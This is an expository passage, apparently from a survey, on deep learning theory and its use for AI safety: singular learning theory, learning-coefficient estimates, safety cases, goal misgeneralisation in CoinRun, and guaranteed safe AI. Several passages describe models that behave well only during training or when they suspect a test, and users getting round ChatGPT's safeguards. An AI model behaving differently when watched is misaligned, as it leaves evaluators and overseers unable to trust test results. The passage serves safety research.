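The evidence for recurring patterns is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Vision models and language models seem to represent things in more similar ways as they improve, but Simon and colleagues cite newer evidence that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

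This work studies the typical case rather than the worst case. For a linearised network, theorists can calculate the expected test error from the kernel, the structure of the inputs and the function to be learned, and the results match experiments closely. Simon and colleagues want theorists to state where the theory stops working, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

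### The dispute over its usefulness

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, found the case for *some* theory stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. Chan said that the field had mostly explained effects that were already known, and that deep learning engineers reported its theories had not helped them with language models. Chan considered μP a limited exception, because engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. The calculation with a single hidden unit supports this, since it gives the right exponent without any theorem about infinite width.

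Chan's other objection was that learning mechanics isn't meant to show what a particular network has learned, so it could not, for example, help an auditor identify the procedure a model uses to answer a question. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their project to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and they say their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope to use it to explain how those mechanisms form and to test assumptions that researchers make when looking for them, but this work is still mostly at the planning stage.

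They had answered some other objections in advance. They met the complaint that language models are too complicated by arguing that theories of single components are already useful, citing μP, optimisers and methods for tracing the influence of training data. They responded to calls for a theory of data instead by saying that the field needs both. They also doubted that AI systems working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory before people did. They wrote that in April, and the AI-generated proofs of the following autumn make it less safe to assume, at least for the mathematical part of the work.

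Soon afterwards, in a note under *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post about the random-label experiment, Chan reported having become slightly more positive, at least about mean-field theory. Chan had thought of μP as one gifted person's achievement, but then learned that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through random networks. Chan now thought that a research tradition that builds on its own results and makes predictions that hold up deserved more credit, but still considered it far from established that any theory would explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

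The retreat is reasonable because μP shows that an average-case theory of training can make a prediction that saves money. But one such success doesn't show that the same methods will answer the questions Chan cares about most.

### A kernel that changes during training

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (May 2026), Litman and Guo address generalisation directly. They return to the equation for the training error but let the kernel change, and they add up its effects along the path that training actually took.

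Training can affect a prediction only by changing the weights. Suppose two messages have identical word counts but opposite labels. Their effects on the weights cancel, so the disagreement between them remains in the training error and does not affect the prediction for any new message. Litman and Guo use "reservoir" for the directions of error that training never reduces, and "signal channel" for those it does. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot influence any test prediction, however much the kernel changes.

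This exact result covers only errors that training leaves in place. A network that ends with zero training error, as in the random-label experiment, has fitted all of its noise, so none remains in the reservoir. For noise in the signal channel, Litman and Guo rely on a different argument. Real patterns push the weights the same way in batch after batch, so their effect grows in proportion to training time. The random parts of the batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. The argument also assumes that replacing a couple of training examples would not change the slopes much.

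They also prove that, for the squared loss, the movement of the training outputs determines the movement of the test outputs exactly. In their experiment, the kernel's change reached 4.8 times its original size, so training was far from lazy. The predicted movement had a correlation of 0.991 with the true movement and a relative error of 16.5%. But calculating the prediction requires the kernel between training and test inputs along the whole training path, so an engineer can use it to explain a finished run but not to predict beforehand how good the network will be.

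The theory does lead to a rule for use during training. For each weight, compare the slopes from the *b* examples in a batch, and update the weight only if

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

where μ is the average slope and σ² its variance over the batch. With 65 examples and a variance of 1, the threshold is 1/64. An average slope of 0.2 passes, because its square is 0.04, and one of 0.1 does not. Litman and Guo report that adding this rule to Adam sped up grokking fivefold (grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data). When they fine-tuned a language model on unreliable human preferences, the rule improved the result and kept the model three times closer to its starting behaviour.

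They describe the rule as training directly on the test error, without held-out data. The derivation treats each example in a batch as a small test for the others. This works only if all the examples come from the same source as the data the model will later be used on.

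## Singular learning theory and its use on trained models, 2009 to 2026

Litman and Guo's equations do not determine which of many solutions with the same training loss a network will reach. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had studied that question for an idealised learner before deep learning became dominant. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, sets out the theorems of what researchers now call singular learning theory. In recent years AI safety researchers have applied it to trained networks, hoping to use the shape of the loss around a network's weights to infer what the network has learned.

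The idealised learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies each prior by the probability that setting gives the training data. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. Bayes' rule fixes the posterior here, whereas in a PAC-Bayes bound the user may choose any posterior. The learner averages the predictions of all the networks, weighted by the posterior, instead of picking one network.

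### Where the classical formula fails

Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. With *d* parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is then proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

Neural networks break this assumption. A hidden unit in the small spam filter computed $v\max(0,\,wx+b)$. Doubling *w* and *b* and halving *v* leaves every output unchanged, so the best settings form a curve instead of a point. The loss is constant along the curve, which makes det *H* zero, and the formula divides by zero. A unit that never switches on has the same effect, because its *v* can change without affecting the outputs. Statisticians call such models singular.

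The correct volumes are easy to work out for tiny examples. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares the loss $w^2$, for *w* between −1 and 1, with $a^2b^2$, where *a* and *b* both lie in that range. The first is at most ε when *w* is within √ε of zero, an interval of length 2√ε. The second is at most ε when |*ab*| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where both numbers are positive, *b* can be anything up to 1 if *a* is below √ε, and anything up to √ε/*a* otherwise. The four quarters together have the area

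$$4\sqrt\varepsilon+4\int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{a}\,da=4\sqrt\varepsilon+2\sqrt\varepsilon\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

The table adds an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

| Loss | Volume within ε of the minimum | Share of all settings at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1% | 1/2 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.008% | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon+2\sqrt\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 5.6% | 1/2 |

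The last two losses have the same number of parameters, but good settings are about 700 times as common for $a^2b^2$. In general the volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

when ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and *m*, called the multiplicity, is 2 for $a^2b^2$ and 1 for the other two losses. A classical model has λ = *d*/2, and a singular one usually has less. Apart from the logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so λ is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a setting twice as close to the best one.

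### Accuracy against simplicity

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy $F_n$. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to all *n* training examples, and a low value means that the model as a whole predicted the data well. In the form that Watanabe uses in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022),

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{a remainder that stays bounded}$$

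Here $w_0$ is a best setting of the weights and $L_n(w_0)$ is its average loss on the data. The term λ ln *n* comes from the volumes. After *n* examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the lowest still have much posterior probability. They fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln *n*.

A companion theorem gives the expected test error, measured as the loss in excess of the best possible predictor:

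$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+\text{terms that shrink faster than }\frac1n$$

A classical model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so its expected excess loss after training on ten million examples is 0.05 nats. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 50,000, the expected excess loss is 0.005 nats, so counting parameters would overestimate it tenfold.

Both theorems assume i.i.d. examples and a prior that rules out none of the settings considered. As Levine states them, they also require that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the loss is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Another condition limits how much the loss varies from example to example. The results hold as *n* goes to infinity, and they describe the averaged predictions, not those of any single network.

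The same expansion applies to a small region around one solution, so it can be used to compare the free energies of two solutions. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 nats higher than B, but its λ is 10 lower. A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01*n* is less than 10 ln *n*, which holds up to about 9,100 examples, and B has the lower free energy after that. Because the posterior depends exponentially on the free energy, it can move almost entirely from A to B over a narrow range of *n*. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, grow as *n* raised to the difference in λ.

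### Measuring λ with noise

Calculating λ exactly requires resolving the singularities of the loss algebraically, which is feasible only for small or special models. It also depends on the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) includes a method for estimating λ from the training loss alone, which avoids both problems.

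Edmund Lau and colleagues adapted this to a single trained solution $w^*$. A computer takes gradient steps from $w^*$, adds random noise to each one, and keeps pulling the weights back towards the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{average of }L_n(w)\text{ during the noisy run}-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

with β usually set to about 1/ln *n*. For the loss $w^2$, an ideal sampler visits a bell curve of variance 1/(2*n*β), so the average loss rises by 1/(2*n*β) and the estimate is ½, as it should be. For a network trained on a million examples, a rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 720. Researchers call the quantity being estimated the local learning coefficient.

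*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested such estimates against the exact values of λ that mathematicians had derived for deep linear networks. For the most degenerate solutions, those with the lowest λ, the networks had up to about 100 million weights. For more typical solutions, even the exact calculation required too much computation beyond about 10,000 weights.

All five samplers were accurate on average at some step size, but a significant share of the plain sampler's runs diverged at step sizes where the others were accurate. Samplers that adapt the step for each weight, as Adam does, worked over a wider range of step sizes and were better at ranking solutions by λ. The plain sampler underestimated λ for the most degenerate solutions, while the adaptive ones overestimated it for typical solutions. Bias that varies between solutions is awkward for a method meant to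 compare them. In a real network there is no known λ to check against, and the plain sampler can return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning.

No theorem explains why the estimates work as well as they do or guarantees that the sampler behind them converges, although singular learning theory was meant to restore some rigour to deep learning. The usual convergence proofs require the slope of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with *N* layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so its slope grows much faster. Watanabe's theorem about the estimate assumes a bounded region, but the noisy runs had no hard boundary.

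### Stages and grokking

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues tracked the estimate as a small transformer trained for 50,000 steps. The model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens. The estimate changed unevenly, dividing training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do, including the formation of an induction circuit. This circuit is a pair of cooperating heads that completes repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat" has occurred once, the circuit makes "cat" a more likely prediction after a second "the".

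Grokking is a harder test because the training loss hardly moves while the network starts to generalise. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. The network soon fitted its training examples but failed on new sums for a long time. The estimated λ, which was calculated only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums climbed. This is consistent with the network moving from a complicated solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

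The evidence for λ in particular is weaker. Total curvature, a much older measure, also peaked and fell around the transition. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalised, when λ kept falling and curvature rose. The final λ increased in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned to add. A low λ is therefore informative only when compared with the λ of other solutions of the same network.

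Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not show that the solution that generalises is simpler. For 1,024 units, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising, and 80,896 for a generic solution after the network has learned features. The comparison is unfair because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and because a solution that in effect used fewer units would have a lower λ than the generic value.

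### Opposing staircases

In the usual transition, the Bayesian learner moves to a solution with lower loss but higher λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the system gets. The proof requires, roughly, that no single run can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same start. Deterministic environments meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy.

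The test of the prediction used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random square. The estimates are averages over 25 training runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
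| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped at each change of stage while λ jumped. In the last stage λ gradually declined although the mouse's behaviour stayed the same, which suggests that training kept simplifying the network.

This was a real prediction, and it came true in a toy world chosen for its clear stages. The experiment does not show that the trade-off between regret and λ caused the transitions, because any policy that responds to more of what the mouse sees might well have a higher λ, regardless of why gradient descent found it.

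### Choosing data to steer training

Intervening is a better test of causes. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to choose the training data that will give a network a desired internal structure. Their tool is the susceptibility, the rate at which some average over the posterior changes when one example gets slightly more weight. They estimate it by adding noise to the weights and recording how the loss on that example varies together with the loss due to one part of the network. If $dh$ lists small changes to the weights of the examples and $d\mu$ the resulting changes in the network's measured structure, then

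$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To get a desired $d\mu$, they solve this equation for the smallest suitable $dh$.

The first test was on the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter transformer. Susceptibilities were used to identify the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, and new models were then trained with those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times, with four models for each setting. The circuit hardly formed when the tokens were left out, and it formed earlier and more strongly when they were counted two or four times. Models trained with the tokens counted once typically had one induction head, while those trained with them counted four times often had three. Removing repeated phrases would be expected to hurt a circuit for repeated phrases, so this mainly shows that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens.

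In the second, more informative experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

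Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design two kinds of extra training strings. Both rules reject these strings, so adding them doesn't directly favour either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each data set.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
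| With "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. A held-out test drawn from the training source could not have detected the difference. The "almost equal" strings also moved the models in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler instead of making counting more complicated, as intended. Wang and Murfet suspect the change was too large for an equation that describes very small changes.

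### A billion parameters

By 2026 researchers had applied these estimates to language models with several billion parameters, but without an independent account of what the measured parts do. In November, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which studies how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, closes brackets. They disabled and altered parts of the model to identify 26 components that are responsible for most of this behavior. They then examined the geometry around all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks) at 154 points in training.

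The standard sampler was unsuitable at this scale. It moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the area around the trained solution. Pulling the weights more strongly toward that solution produced an estimate that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues instead accepted only changes that kept the predictions nearly the same.

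In the finished model, ranking components by the resulting estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the damage from disabling each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation). The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. But pairing the curvature with the *average* importance of all components gave 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. A simpler measurement, the effect of scaling a component's output slightly up or down, reached 0.97, and curvature added no information beyond it, partly because scaling an output is so similar to disabling it. Ordinary curvature also accounted for nearly all of the estimate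 of λ, which higher-order effects typically changed by only 0.03%. The geometry does carry information about mechanisms in this model, but second derivatives capture most of it.

### The safety argument

Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) explains why this work might matter for safety. Two models can have the same training loss, and even behave identically on all the training data, but produce their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently in use. The most worrying case is a model that acts as its developers want only during training. Neither tests on data like the training data nor any bound on average error for such data can distinguish it from a trustworthy model.

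Murfet and William Troiani proposed a hypothesis that could help here, structural Bayesianism, which holds that a network's internal mechanisms leave traces in the shape of the loss around its weights. If so, auditors could look for a mechanism by measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the weights or the data. Hoogland points out that the usual methods of aligning a model are ordinary training methods with different data. Developers could therefore use a theory of how data shape mechanisms to choose their training data. The bracket experiment is a small-scale version of that plan.

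### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorems describe Bayesian learning, but neural networks are normally trained by gradient descent. A Bayesian posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, while the result of gradient descent also depends on the starting weights, the step size and the batch size. In the bracket experiment, different runs on the same original data ended up with different rules. Given two equally accurate solutions, a Bayesian posterior would shift towards the one with the lower λ as the amount of data grew.

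A more technical obstacle is that the plateaus between stages in deep linear networks lie near saddle points. Some directions lead down from a saddle, so the volume of settings that are at least nearly as good does not shrink to zero, and the definition of λ no longer applies. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem.

Hoogland concedes the gap. Researchers treat gradient descent as if it were Bayesian learning, derive predictions and check them on real networks. This has some theoretical support, since Stephan Mandt and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent with a constant step size and random batches can approximately sample from a posterior. Wang and Murfet still call the correspondence a hypothesis and count their own results as evidence for it. The "almost nested" result is the best of that evidence, because they measured λ and predicted which rule would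 win before training the models. But strings that are hard for one algorithm might also put it at a disadvantage under other theories of training.

Another weakness is the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for the number of examples a developer has, but λ/*n* is an approximation with an error of unknown size. The grokking experiment has only 2,809 possible sums, and the generic λ of 80,896 is 29 times that number, so a formula for *n* going to infinity is of little use there. Hoogland says that the theory "solves" generalisation for Bayesian learners on familiar data, and puts the word in quotation marks because of these conditions.

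Even if the theory were exact, the simplest solution might not be the one the developer intended. Levine notes that nothing in the theorems favours the intended solution over a shortcut that fits the same data. Elliott and colleagues use the formula to show how training could go wrong. A policy with higher regret can be favoured if its λ is lower by more than (*n*/ln *n*) times the difference in regret. The mouse that heads for the corner is simpler than the one that looks for cheese, so a developer who stopped training at the second stage would have got a mouse with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues also suggest extending patterning to reinforcement learning, so that developers could steer training towards the behaviour they want.

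To handle inputs unlike the training data, Hoogland proposes treating the shift as a small change in the data and using susceptibilities to calculate its first-order effect, with higher-order terms for larger shifts. Physicists often succeed with two or three such terms, and Hoogland hopes the same will be true of neural networks. The "almost equal" strings were a modest change to a toy data set, but the first-order prediction of their effect on λ had the wrong sign.

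## Which theory could support a safety claim

Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI researchers have begun to adapt the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, cites a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to do serious damage.

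The easiest safety argument to support is that a model is unable to do harm, but that argument stops holding when models improve. The developer of a capable model has to argue either that safeguards would stop it from doing harm or that it would not try. For example, the developer of an office assistant built on a language model might need to support the claim "This assistant will not send customers' private data to outsiders."

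### What a proof would need

The claim needs a definition of a leak. A program can check whether an outgoing message contains a customer record word for word, but it would miss a paraphrase, or a request that a colleague forward the file. A proof about this check could therefore be correct and leave the data unprotected. A word like "harmful" is even harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts outside the conversation. It adds that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

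The evidence also has to cover rare events. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no leak. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result in *n* tests is $(1-p)^n$. Rates that would make this chance smaller than 5% are implausible, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n\ge 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\text{about }\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

If 10,000 tests produce no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of only 1.2%, because it doesn't use the absence of failures. But an assistant with a leak rate of 0.03% would leak about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require three billion tests without a leak, and an assistant with that leak rate would still have a 63% chance of leaking at least once in a billion uses.

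Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If the failure rate is constant, a million miles supports that conclusion with 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three million. They also note that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier miles would no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

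More testing cannot repair that. If the tests and real use differ by at most τ in the probability they give to any set of situations, the leak rate in use is at most

$$\frac3n+\tau$$

With τ at 1%, the limit on the leak rate after 10,000 tests without a leak is 1.03%, or about ten million leaks in a billion uses. A hundred times as many tests would lower it only to 1.0003%, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from τ.

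People who search for failures try to send inputs as different as possible from those used in tests. If an assistant leaks 0.03% of the time, even an unskilled attacker who sends it 10,000 random requests has a 95% chance of causing at least one leak, and can then repeat the request that worked. Skilled attackers need far fewer attempts. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got around its safeguards within a day. To show that an assistant is protected against a determined attacker, a safety claim must cover every input the attacker could send. An average over typical inputs isn't enough.

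The system under test can also widen the difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. If a model behaved better when it suspected a test, even a long clean record would be uninformative.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can also pass every test drawn from the same source as its training data and still have learned the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well,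 but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than agents that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced the agents slightly.

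None of the classical guarantees would have ruled this out. On the training levels, "go right" and "go to the coin" always earn the same reward. A convergence guarantee could have shown that training reached the highest possible reward, which both rules achieve. A generalisation bound could have shown that the agent would do as well on new levels from the same source, which it did. Training on ten times as many of these levels would have tightened the bound, but the two rules would still have earned the same reward on every level. A bound with a penalty for complexity might even have favoured the wrong rule, since "go right" probably takes fewer bits to describe.

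An ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem for the same reason. Even if the test had moved the coin in 2% of levels, the problem would have looked minor, because an agent that misses the coin in 41% of those levels and never fails elsewhere has an overall failure rate of 0.8%.

A small change to training can be enough when developers know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues got much better results by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Agents that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared across a large region during training.

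In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was correct, because the training data did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. A theorem about how well the agents fitted those data could not have determined it either.

A theory could predict which rule training will produce. Levine poses this as an open problem for a one-dimensional version of the coin game. For a linear policy the answer is known, and it depends on how the engineer represents the input. Suppose the agent moves right if $wd+b$ is positive and left if it is negative, where *d* is the distance to the coin, negative when the coin is on the left. In every training example the coin is 5 squares to the right. Gradient descent from zero changes *w* and *b* in proportion to their inputs, 5 and 1, so they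 stay in that ratio. When the coin is 5 squares to the left, the score is proportional to 5 × (−5) + 1 = −24, so the agent moves left, toward the coin.

If the engineer instead records the distance as a fraction of a 100-square level, 5 squares become 0.05. The ratio of *w* to *b* is then 0.05 to 1, the score is proportional to 0.05 × (−0.05) + 1, or about 1, and the agent runs away from the coin. Both versions contain the same information and fit the training data perfectly. For a network with a hidden layer, Levine lists the question as open even with two hidden units and a coin that never moves during training.

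### What each theory could add

The table compares the theories that earlier sections described. For a safety case the last column is the most important.

| Theory | What it asserts | Main assumptions | Largest system so far | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex guarantees | Training gets within a known distance of the lowest loss, and margin bounds limit the test error | Convex loss; i.i.d. data for the test error | Linear and kernel models | The training guarantee holds, but the error bound no longer applies |
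| PAC-Bayes bounds | Average error is below a stated figure with high probability | A prior fixed before seeing the data; usually i.i.d. examples | 70 billion parameters, for other continuations of the training texts | No limit without labelled examples from the new source |
| Wide-network theory | How training proceeds and, in the kernel limit, what the network will output | Very wide layers; in the kernel limit, weights that barely move | 6.7 billion parameters, for choosing step sizes | Gives the output on any input in the kernel limit, but not whether it is acceptable |
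| Singular learning theory | Which solutions a Bayesian learner favours, and its expected error | Bayesian learning; i.i.d. data; a number of examples that goes to infinity | Several billion parameters, for estimates of the local learning coefficient | Estimates for small shifts, with the wrong sign in one toy experiment |
| Scaling laws | Average loss for a given size, amount of data and computation | The same training recipe and mix of data; a curve that continues | 70 billion parameters in a direct test | No prediction without a new fit |

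Convex guarantees could cover a small component of the office assistant. An engineer might train a linear filter on the model's internal activity to flag messages that contain private data. With a suitable penalty on the weights, this training problem has a single best solution, so an auditor with the same data could repeat the training and check for the same result. A match would rule out a botched training run, but the filter could still be detecting the wrong thing.

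A PAC-Bayes bound could provide the step that limits a component's average error. The obvious component to apply it to is a judge, a second model that reads outgoing messages. Such a bound is most useful when examples of leaks are too scarce for the developer to set many aside for testing. But the limits that Lamb and colleagues obtained for real judges were between 17% and 36%, far above 0.03%.

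Scaling laws fit best in an argument from inability, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. A developer could use them to estimate how much better the next model will predict text, and decide how soon to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. The weak step is inferring abilities from loss. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and an error in that direction could lead a developer to treat a dangerous model as safe.

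Safety researchers often experiment on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. Wide-network theory could one day justify that inference. Through μP, it already justifies carrying step sizes over from small models to large ones, but nobody has shown that a tendency to leak data carries over in the same way. Simon and colleagues name rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the goals of learning mechanics, but do not claim that the theory already provides them.

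Singular learning theory comes closest to addressing the problem in the coin example, how to tell apart two rules that agree on all the training data. The bracket experiment did this for small transformers. In a safety case, this kind of measurement might show an auditor where to test further, but it could not yet support the conclusion by itself, since simpler measurements contained nearly all of the same information in the billion-parameter model.

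The remaining step is to infer from tests how a model will behave in use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might let developers extrapolate from tests in a narrow domain to a broader one. They cite Watanabe's work as one step towards such a theory. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a funding programme that began in 2025, invites proposals in learning theory, among other fields.

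### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think developers should wait for such a theory. They propose proving properties of the network's effects on its surroundings without explaining the network itself, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

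For the office assistant, the specification might allow traffic only to a list of approved addresses, and the world model would describe the network hardware. The verifier would then prove that the software controlling the connection enforces the list for every message the assistant could produce. The proof would not depend on the inputs being typical, so neither distribution shift nor an attacker would weaken it as long as the hardware behaved as described. The proof would not cover an assistant that persuaded an employee to read the data out over the telephone.

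The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure. If the chance of failing at each step is one in a thousand, that falls to 37%. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verification methods from 0 to 10 and puts automated attacks on a system at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester knows how much of the space of possible situations remains unchecked.

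Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues against this approach in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can handle. The world model doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to show that it matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list possible threats and examine each one. The talk also criticizes a proposal to require proof that whatever DNA synthesis machines produce is safe for humans, because such a proof would take far more biology than anyone knows.

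Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both the DNA proposal and the 2024 paper, answered in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by another co-author, Nora Ammann. Omohundro agrees that proofs about the weights of transformers are impractical. The plan puts a gatekeeper between the AI and the machine, and the gatekeeper allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. For DNA, a safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to enforce the list. This answers the objection about biology, but it leaves the board with the hard question of which sequences are safe.

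Ammann's own answer is that the world model can be accurate without being exact, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real behaviour always lies within the range the model allows, a proof for the whole range covers reality. The difficulty is finding a range wide enough to include the real behaviour but narrow enough to prove anything useful. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that this is feasible "risible", and the agenda vaporware. Hatfield-Dodds praises monitoring a system while it runs, but adds that this would be pointless for anyone who believed there was a guarantee. That last point is too strong, because Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check whether the world still fits the model, which the proof assumes.

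The approach has since moved towards problems with clear boundaries. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on it, which Dalrymple initially directed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because ordinary AI models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. Its leading candidate for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The change of target supports both sides. Proofs suit firewalls, and the method looks practical where engineers can write down the rules, but the critics'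 doubts about open-ended systems remain unanswered.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

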